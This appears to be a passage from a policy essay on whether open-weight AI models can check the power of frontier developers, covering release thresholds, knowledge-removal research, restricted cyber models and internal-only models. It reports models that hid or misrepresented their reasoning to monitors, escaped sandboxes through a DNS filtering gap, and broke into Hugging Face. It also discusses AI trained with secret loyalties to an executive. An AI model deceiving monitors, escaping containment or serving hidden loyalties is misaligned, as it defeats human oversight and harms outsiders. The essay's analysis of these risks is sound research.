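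Events in 2026 only partly fit the idea that governments wait for a disaster before acting. American officials restricted Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak, and the Chinese ministries proposed banning exports of malware-generating AI as a precaution. But these measures were less disruptive than a ban on open weights would have been, and neither government imposed one. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on within three weeks, and the Chinese draft did not cover most exports.

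The Hugging Face break-in in July is a poor test of what happens after an attack. Zhong Yan (2026) explains in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* that the intruders were OpenAI's models, whose safeguards researchers had lowered for a security test. A ban on open weights would not have prevented the break-in. Writing on *Qiushi*'s website that month, Zhong blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety and urged countries to encourage open source while strengthening their defences.

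Qing reports that criminals also used AI in 2026 to automate attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities around the world. China's government did not respond by banning open weights, and a few weeks before Qing's essay it had proposed automatic licences for them. This counts somewhat against Alexander's prediction, but Qing does not name the models or the cities. Officials may not have known whether the attackers used a published model, or may not have thought the damage serious enough to justify a ban.

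Both problems make the prediction difficult to test. Investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, particularly if it ran on the attacker's own machine. And if "serious" has no fixed meaning, anyone can dismiss an attack that doesn't lead to a ban as too small. A fairer test would be an attack that investigators traced to an open model and that did at least as much harm as Alexander's own examples, which were billions of dollars in damage or several deaths. If governments still allowed companies to publish similar models a year later, the prediction would have failed.

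A ban might also be narrower than Alexander expects. If criminals used a Chinese model against an American hospital, Congress could ban Chinese models but not American ones. Chinese officials would have less reason to stop their own developers, because the victims were abroad and China would lose foreign users under a ban. An attack inside China would be more likely to change their policy. So even after several countries passed bans, a capable developer somewhere might still be free to publish.

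If every important government did ban open weights after an attack, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, including at least one dangerous enough to have caused the ban. Closed models could continue to improve, but open models would in effect stay at the level they had reached when the attack happened, because newer ones would have to come from leaks or from developers who broke the law.

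## Whether misuse thresholds match the capabilities that give power

When governments and developers decide which weights are too dangerous to publish, they mostly consider what an outsider could do with them. The argument that open weights fail at the highest levels of capability is about the people who already have the model. Its second premise is that the abilities that give a decisive advantage arrive no earlier than the abilities that trigger release thresholds. If an ability gave its holder great power without crossing any threshold, a developer could publish the model without breaking a promise.

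Dario Amodei's July proposals for Anthropic also address the two dangers separately, with mandatory tests to limit misuse and chip controls to limit the power of authoritarian governments. A model could pass all the tests and still give its owner a dangerous amount of power.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the skills most useful for taking control of a country, mainly weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. The three risk factors in the report all require AI far more capable than the models of early 2025.

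One capability that gives power is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse illegal or unethical orders. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI systems would no longer have that restraint, and strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The leader might not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

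AI systems might also have secret loyalties. An executive at an AI company could train a model to serve the executive while appearing to serve its users. That model could then build the same loyalty into its successors, until one of them was running military equipment. In 2025 this would have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed, but if AI did the research, there might be no colleagues involved.

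Open weights most directly address the remaining risk factor, exclusive access to the strongest AI. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same abilities, a small group would struggle to take over a country because others could keep it in check. But it expects developers to keep military research and advanced hacking abilities from the public for safety reasons, so it proposes sharing capabilities with several independent groups, among other remedies.

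Open weights would do less about the other two risk factors. A good open model would not make an AI soldier refuse an order. Forethought worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing. An open model might narrow that gap and help outsiders look for secret loyalties, but the outsiders would also need access to the company's model.

### Which abilities have thresholds

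Three leading American developers set different thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but it still used those three categories to rate its models in November.

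The table compares these thresholds with the power an ability might give someone if no one else had it. The last column is a matter of judgment and assumes the AI is much better than human experts.

| Ability | Anthropic threshold | Google threshold | OpenAI threshold | Would being the only holder give power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little, if the holder already has experts |
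| Cyber offence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if defenders are much weaker |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by bringing other abilities sooner |
| Developing weapons such as autonomous drones | Named, but not yet tested | No | No | Yes, if the holder can build them |
| Persuasion | No | Exploratory | No | Perhaps, if the holder can reach enough people |
| Strategic planning | No | No | No | Perhaps, if the holder can carry out the plans |
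| Doing the work of soldiers and officials | No | No | No | Yes, once armies and governments adopt it |
| Translation | No | No | No | No |

A developer may withhold a model over a capability for which its policy has no threshold. Anthropic withheld Mythos largely because of its hacking ability, although its current policy has no separate threshold for hacking.

The companies differ most on persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company moved persuasion out of the framework in April 2025. OpenAI now handles it through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. Google has since added a provisional threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs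 and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and DeepSeek's December policy also covers manipulation.

To measure this ability, Google DeepMind (2026) records people's attitudes, randomly assigns them to three groups, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour after the experiment. One group gets no AI, another talks to a model told to steer them, and the third talks to a model without that explicit instruction. This can show how well a model persuades one person, but political power also depends on how many people the model talks to. If a model changes the mind of one user in a hundred, a company with 200 million users could change two million minds, while a campaigner who used the same model's published weights to reach 10,000 people would change 100.

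Anthropic comes closest to covering the replacement of staff. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that organisations rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage leading to a global catastrophe. The company expects this may eventually include systems inside governments. The threshold might apply to a model with a secret loyalty, but an AI official that openly obeyed its lawful superior would not be committing sabotage, even if a human official would have refused the same order.

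### Four examples

A model's ability to help make biological weapons can cross a misuse threshold without giving its user much power. Suppose a model raises an amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1% to 20%, and a trained virologist's from 80% to 85%. The developer is concerned about the amateur's 19-point gain. A government that already employs virologists gains only 5 points, and it would still have a weapon that is hard to aim and of little use for governing anyone. Anthropic's second biological threshold is more relevant to power, because it covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists able to design new weapons, whom even a rich state might lack.

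A model's hacking ability can cross a misuse threshold and also help someone gain power. Forethought describes an attacker who breaks into many of a country's autonomous weapons at once, disabling some and taking over others. A criminal could use similar skills against hospitals, so a threshold meant to stop criminals would also cover the model most useful for a coup. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, placed a model, Astra, at the company's Critical level for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

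Strategic planning might give power without crossing any of these thresholds. Suppose a president has sole use of a model that plans better than any human adviser, and asks it which emergency powers the courts would be slow to review, which officials to replace first, and how to keep opponents from uniting. Lawyers and political consultants answer questions like these every day, so no single answer looks like help with a catastrophe. An opposition with the same model could ask what the president was likely to do next and prepare for it.

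Translation has no misuse threshold, and it gives little power even to a company with the only good model. That company might make a lot of money, but its customers could go back to human translators. Publishing the weights would lower prices without affecting who could govern the country.

### What happens when thresholds and power come apart

A developer publishes or withholds a model's weights as a whole, so a threshold for one subject can keep all the model's other abilities private too. Suppose a developer will not publish any model that scores above 60 in virology, and its new model scores 65 in virology and 90 in software. If the best closed model scores 92 in software and the best publishable alternative scores 70, withholding the new model leaves outsiders 22 points behind in software instead of 2. They may have no interest in virology, but they need the software skills to protect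 their own systems or build competing models.

OpenAI's newest models come close to this situation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the company's main model for everyday work. OpenAI can sell access to Sol behind safeguards, but it would have trouble justifying the release of Sol's weights given those ratings. Outsiders therefore cannot download Sol even for ordinary work, although OpenAI did not rate it High for AI self-improvement.

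In such a case, Google's framework would let the company accept weaker protection of the weights if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google could count a wider distribution of power among those benefits, though the framework does not mention this. Google would also have to judge the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, which is difficult when users can remove the safeguards.

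Where an ability has no threshold, the developer has more freedom to release the model, but a rule against dangerous releases doesn't require it to release safe ones. It might publish the superb strategic planner, and then the second premise would be wrong about planning and open weights could check power there. But it could also keep the planner private because customers would pay for it, or because its executives wanted to be the only people using it. It would not have to give a safety reason, and outsiders might not learn that it had the model.

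Developers may be unlikely to publish such a planner anyway, because they build general models whose skills tend to improve together. A model that could out-plan every human adviser would probably also know enough biology or write good enough code to cross a misuse threshold. Forethought also expects that once AI can automate AI research, the abilities useful for a coup could all arrive around the same time. If so, the second premise might hold for strategic planning even though no developer has set a threshold for it.

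### AI research as a measure of power

Thresholds for AI research differ from the others because they measure what a model does for its own developer. Anthropic's threshold covers models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in fields where rapid progress might disrupt the "global balance of power". Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples, but for now it tests only AI research, because it considers this easier to assess and thinks that faster AI research could quickly bring the other dangers.

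A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI advances at twice the usual rate for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic measures that rate by its models' abilities, so doubling researchers' productivity does not count unless the models also improve twice as fast. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean two ninefold increases in one year, or 81-fold growth.

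Google has one threshold for AI that has already sped up progress substantially beyond the historical rate, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. OpenAI's highest threshold is more demanding. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises it for requiring a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months.

 

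By that critique's estimate, about three years' worth of ordinary progress could accumulate before OpenAI's threshold took effect, which would take seven months at five times the normal pace. Its other criticisms are that OpenAI does not define its unit of progress and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in which no outsider had evaluated GPT-5.5.

These thresholds are imperfect measures of power because they compare a developer with its own past, while a developer's power depends on its position relative to others. Suppose two companies start level and one doubles its pace for a year. It makes two years' progress and finishes a year ahead. If both double their pace, they stay level, although both have crossed Anthropic's threshold. A company that was already far ahead might gain a dangerous lead without speeding up enough to cross the threshold.

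The thresholds are also hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

When a model crosses one of these thresholds, the main response is to guard it more closely. Google recommends exceptional security for models that can fully automate AI research, because anyone who had one and enough computing power could soon reach much stronger capabilities. Google could do the same with its own model. Better security keeps the model from thieves and hostile states, but it also leaves only the developer able to use it.

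Anthropic addresses this problem in its recommendations for the industry, which call for controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass, but it does not promise to meet them unilaterally. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insiders who might misuse its models for weapons, hacking or manipulation.

OpenAI's November ratings give the second premise some support. Both GPT-6.2 models had reached the highest level for hacking, but the better one had reached only the lower of two levels for self-improvement. At least at OpenAI, a model became too dangerous to publish before it could transform AI research.

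### Removing dangerous knowledge

If developers could remove the dangerous knowledge from a model, they could publish the rest, and a model that crossed a biology threshold would no longer have to keep its software skills private. Thinking Machines hopes to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, but only where those capabilities depend on specialised knowledge, and it calls this an open research question.

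The simplest method is to filter the training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about weapons of mass destruction, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. This reduced the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, while preserving their useful abilities. For example, if guessing scored 25% and an unfiltered model scored 40%, the filtered model would score 35%, so two-thirds of the advantage would remain.

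Other experiments had stronger results. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. With this filtering, training a model with 1.8 billion weights to a given level in medicine took 7,000 times as much computing power, and the effect was greater in larger models.

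A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer that also wants a full version for vetted laboratories has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic. For each dangerous subject, the method adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but most or all of the learning happens in the virology module. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

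The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as never training on that subject, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. Little of the deleted knowledge returned when the researchers retrained the model on malicious data. By contrast, a method that tries to make a finished model forget only suppressed the knowledge, and retraining brought nearly all of it back. Because each module can be kept or deleted, one training run produces 16 possible versions.

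Roland and colleagues also trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an unrestricted model of the same size in the deleted subject. But larger models were still better at that subject than smaller ones, which matters if the danger threshold is fixed. Suppose a small model scores 40 in virology with its module and 25 without it, while a large one scores 80 and 45. Deletion lowers the large model's score by 35 points and the small one's by only 15, but if the threshold is 42, the large model is still too dangerous to publish.

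Inkling has nearly 200 times as many weights as the largest of these models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never. The researchers measured how well models predicted text but did not test whether anyone could use them for real tasks. Some dangerous skills may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

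Users might restore the missing knowledge without retraining the model. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models could still use dangerous information when researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. A published model trained without virology papers could therefore use one that its user had found. This would be less helpful to a novice who did not know which papers to look for, but a more capable model might find them itself.

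### When attack, defence and power need the same skill

Removing knowledge works best for subjects that most people never need. A hospital, a newspaper or a small country's government could do almost all its work using a model without knowledge of advanced virology, and would be just as able to resist a powerful company. If these removal methods work on large models, developers could publish much stronger general models without giving amateurs a guide to making pathogens.

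Hacking is different because criminals, defenders and people seeking power all need to find flaws in software. Suppose a model finds a flaw in the software that controls a country's military drones. A criminal could use the flaw to steal data, the army's engineers could repair it, and someone planning a coup could use it to take over the drones. If a developer deleted the cybersecurity module from the published copy of the model but kept it in its own, both the criminals and the engineers would lose a tool that the developer still had. If the developer left the module in, everyone would have the skill, including the criminals.

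The method might therefore work technically and still remove capabilities that give people power along with those that enable misuse. The filtered models from Moonshot and Tencent may be safer to publish, but their users would be less able to resist an opponent whose own model had those capabilities.

Automated AI research raises the same difficulty. It depends on programming, mathematics and running experiments, which are also among the most useful things a model can do. If a developer removed these abilities, its published model would be much less valuable, and other developers could not use it to keep up.

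If these methods succeed, biology may stop being a reason to withhold general models. Hacking and AI research would still be reasons, and those are the abilities outsiders would most need in order to check whoever held the strongest model.

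## How developers use the models they withhold

A rule against publishing a model's weights limits everyone's access to the model except the developer's. A company that withholds a model because it is too good at hacking can still use it to find flaws in software. If the model could speed up AI research, the company can use it to help develop the next model.

How lopsided this is depends on who else may use the model. In 2026 developers gave access at four levels:

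| Level | Who can use the model | What they can do with it | Who can stop them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Run as many copies as the company has chips for, retrain it, and use it to build a successor | The company's management, or a government | The research version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Chosen partners | Organisations the developer approves | Use it for agreed purposes, often with fewer refusals | The developer, or its government | Claude Mythos |
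| Hosted service | Anyone who accepts the company's terms | Use it behind filters and monitoring | The developer, or its government | Claude Fable 5 |
| Everyone | Anyone who downloads the weights | Run it, retrain it and pass it on | Almost nobody, once they have a copy | GLM-5.3 |

A model can have several access levels, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An ordinary customer could use it to write a program while much of its hacking ability stayed at the partner level.

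### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Outsiders first learned of Mythos some weeks before Anthropic announced it in April 2026, when Fortune reported on internal documents that the company had accidentally left in a publicly accessible data store. Anthropic then said that AI could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos had found some flaws that had survived decades of human review. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks.

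Anthropic did not put Mythos on general sale, but its own staff and a small number of outside customers could use it. Anthropic also launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model. The partners included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike. Anthropic thought defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would improve a great deal within months.

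Anthropic chose the partners and set the terms, since there were no agreed public criteria for who should get such a model. Within days of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks to discuss the threat. In June the US government overruled some of Anthropic's choices with an order that also barred the partners' foreign employees from using Mythos 5.

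### Head start or private control

A software flaw is useful to attackers only until people install a repair. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a model like Mythos can find, and attackers will have a comparable model in six months. If defenders get Mythos now and repair 80 by then, attackers will find only 20. If everyone gets Mythos now, attackers can look for all 100 while defenders are still repairing them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes the same case for giving defenders access first, and calls the present a "defender's window" that will close when advanced hacking abilities become widely available.

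The head start doesn't help a program that no partner examines, which will still have all 100 flaws when the six months end. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) raises this problem about a later OpenAI model. Large companies can afford the contracts that come with vetted access, but the maintainers of the open-source software they rely on cannot. Those maintainers may face attackers with automated tools before they have comparable tools.

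Under Glasswing, a private company also decided who could defend themselves against attacks that might threaten whole countries. A government whose power grid was not covered would have to persuade an American company to help, and might reasonably feel that it was no longer fully sovereign. Control over access also gives anyone planning a coup a reason to pressure the company's executives or place people on its staff.

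Both descriptions of Glasswing can be true. Defenders have a head start only while other people lack the model, so somebody has to decide who goes without it. Publishing the weights would have ended both Anthropic's power to choose and the defenders' head start. Andy Konwinski's objection to Anthropic's conduct over Fable 5 applies here too, since a company can have good intentions and still not be the right one to decide.

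Glasswing partly followed Forethought's proposal to share dangerous capabilities among independent groups, because partners such as Google and Apple hardly depend on Anthropic for their survival. But Anthropic gave the partners access to Mythos for defensive work and on its own terms, so they could not count on keeping that access in a serious conflict with Anthropic.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for much the same purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. The model is a version of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was one level lower, at High.

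Researchers used the new model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of which were new. They attacked more than five times as many Linux flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the Linux attacks could give someone with an ordinary account complete control of the machine.

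To avoid another incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also built a test that gives the model a difficult assignment in an environment with easily hacked services it must leave alone. Riley reports that without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations.

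At launch, only a select group of approved customers could use the model, all from Daybreak Red, the part of OpenAI's security programme for offensive-style work such as simulated attacks. OpenAI planned to admit all Daybreak Red customers within weeks. By default, it accepts API requests only from approved networks. A separate tier, Daybreak Blue, covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. OpenAI was extending early access to Astra through that tier, including to some individual researchers.

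The Critical rating alone does not explain these restrictions, since OpenAI also gave it to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it sells to ordinary customers. Irregular, an AI security laboratory, found GPT-6 Cyber and the original Astra broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Approved customers mainly gain a model that refuses less, because OpenAI trains its Cyber models to accept some tasks that are useful to both attackers and defenders. If OpenAI published Astra's weights, users could remove the refusals and might end up with a model similar to GPT-6 Cyber.

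The programme is also a business. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth cybersecurity model of the year, and the company had recently hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. The defenders a company chooses to trust are also its customers, so it may prefer those who can pay. People outside the programme can still benefit. Mozilla has released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, and these fixes protect users who never had access to the model.

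By November, defenders could also seek access from more than one company. Google was offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cybersecurity restrictions, and Anthropic had rebuilt its own verification programme around three tiers of access. An organisation that Anthropic turned away could apply to the other two companies. But all three are American, so an order like the one in June could cut off a foreign hospital or ministry from all of them. It would then have to rely on models it had already downloaded or on non-American suppliers.

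### Using Claude to build Claude

A developer can share a model with thousands of partners without sharing the work of building the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, sets out ways to measure how much of that work AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the estimate uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to complete autonomy. When Claude leads a task, it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work with complete autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator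 in more than 90% of it.

Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including messages and documents. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how much of it was automated. Because the models were assessing their own contribution, they might have exaggerated it. They might also have missed planning that people did in conversation.

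Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to Anthropic's internal repositories in May 2026, up from below 10% before early 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic document. Anthropic cautioned in the document that lines of code do not directly measure productivity.

Claude's 26% share also doesn't show how much faster Anthropic is working. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole process would take 74% as long, a speedup of about 1.35 times. METR had better evidence, because Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). For the whole process to go twice as fast,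 the other 74% of the work would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. Claude's help with that work could explain some of that speedup, and extra chips or staff could explain the rest. METR's researchers believed that AI was responsible for much of the acceleration.

That estimate is close to the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which is double the usual rate of progress. Whether Anthropic has reached it depends on which period counts as usual and on whether progress on well-specified tasks represents progress in general. If it has, the policy mainly calls for tighter security, and Anthropic's researchers could keep using the model.

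### The debate over internal-only models

On November 24, Axios reported that this kind of exclusive use might become permanent for the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies, who described unreleased models far more powerful than anything either company sells. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

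Mills's sources were anonymous and outsiders cannot test the models, but some of the models' work is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. According to the sources, the models are also difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them.

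Under one proposal, companies would keep their best models internal and sell products made with them, in fields such as science and business. Customers might get a new material or software that the model had designed, but they could not give the model a task of their own. For example, a newspaper could not ask it to examine the company's public statements, and a rival could not use it to catch up. This would leave the developer with much more power than offering the model as a hosted service would.

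Keeping a model internal makes good sense if the main danger is what customers would do with it, but much less if the company cannot control the model, since its own staff would still be running it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the break-in at Hugging Face supports this, because the models responsible were unreleased and still harmed people outside the company. If the fear is loss of control, the employees who want to stop training have the more consistent position.

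### Pauses in training

Developers have sometimes restricted their own work as well as outsiders' access. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reported that OpenAI was slowing both the development and the release of new models because of security and alignment concerns.

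Another escape followed on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training again. This time it also stopped evaluating its strongest models, and it later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

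Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for an incident. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed initial training from November to January at the earliest, and would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional people to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement.

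These decisions suggest that developers will not always fully exploit a dangerous model. Both companies gave up time they could have used to get further ahead. In his essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The pauses were limited, however, because a company that delays its next model can keep using the ones it has. Anthropic released its proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the month it had planned to start training the new model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible. He estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many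 years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

OpenAI paused because it was worried about models that evaded its controls. Anthropic mainly wanted better alignment and better protection for its weights, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Neither company paused because it had too much power over other people. If Anthropic succeeded, it would have a model that does what the company wants and that nobody else can steal. That would be much safer in most respects, but it would also be ideal for a company that wanted to dominate everyone else.

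### Rules for internal use

Safety frameworks put fewer conditions on using a model internally than on releasing it. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its Critical level. Anthropic and Google rely mainly on tighter security for models that can automate AI research, though Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

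Most of these rules address accidents, theft and misuse by individual employees. A company could follow them all and still use a secure model that follows instructions to plan a campaign against a regulator or design products that ruin its competitors, and some of this would be legal.

Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of how hard internal use is to oversee. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. An automated system checked actions before they happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Another system examined finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. Around 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, went to human reviewers, 凤凰网 reports. The published figures concern dangerous behaviour by the agents, so outsiders cannot tell from them what Anthropic's staff asked the agents to do, or whether the monitoring would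 notice an improper request from an executive.

Outsiders usually do not know which models a company has, when it started using them, or how many copies it runs. Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see inside AI laboratories, and it has begun working with independent evaluators inside the company. Otherwise, most of what the public learned in 2026 came from accidents, anonymous employees, or results the companies chose to publish. Mythos first became public through a leak, and OpenAI's unreleased models drew attention when they broke into another company. Outsiders might not find out about a model that quietly helped its owner gain influence.

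## How long the lead over open models lasts and what it is worth

Even a model that its owner keeps secret may not stay unmatched for long. The argument that open weights cannot check the power of whoever owns the most capable model assumes that the owner can use its advantage before the gap in ability closes. If open models reach the same level a few months later, they still check the owner's power, but late, and much depends on what the owner can do in the meantime.

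### Measurements of the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the best open one and counting the months between them. The newest overall figure comes from Raschka's comparison of December 3, 2026, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. The gap in hacking appears wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 16 finding that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index of cybersecurity tests. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

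In May, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model then available and found the latest date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

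Measuring the lag only when an open model is released gives a shorter figure than averaging it over every day. Suppose an open model is four months behind at release and remains the best open model for three more months. By then it is seven months behind, and its lag has averaged five and a half months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which compares models at release, put the lag at 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, down from a peak of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

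*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. It cautions that the narrower gap does not show whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability seen in April with Mythos and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

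Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch suspects that open developers tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. Interconnects AI found open models closer overall than many people had expected, but very far behind on a few unfamiliar benchmarks and less reliable with long inputs.

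### The lag behind internal models

All these figures compare open models with closed ones that outsiders can test. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and open developers match it four months after its release, they are seven months behind the company's own staff.

Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones leave out any model that a company never releases. If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, open developers would soon catch up with the last public one, and the measured lag would fall to zero while the real lag kept growing.

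Outsiders have little evidence for estimating the difference. Commey notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI identified IM1, an internal research model, as the main driver of the July break-in at Hugging Face. A comparison of public models would not have included IM1.

### What a few months mean in ability

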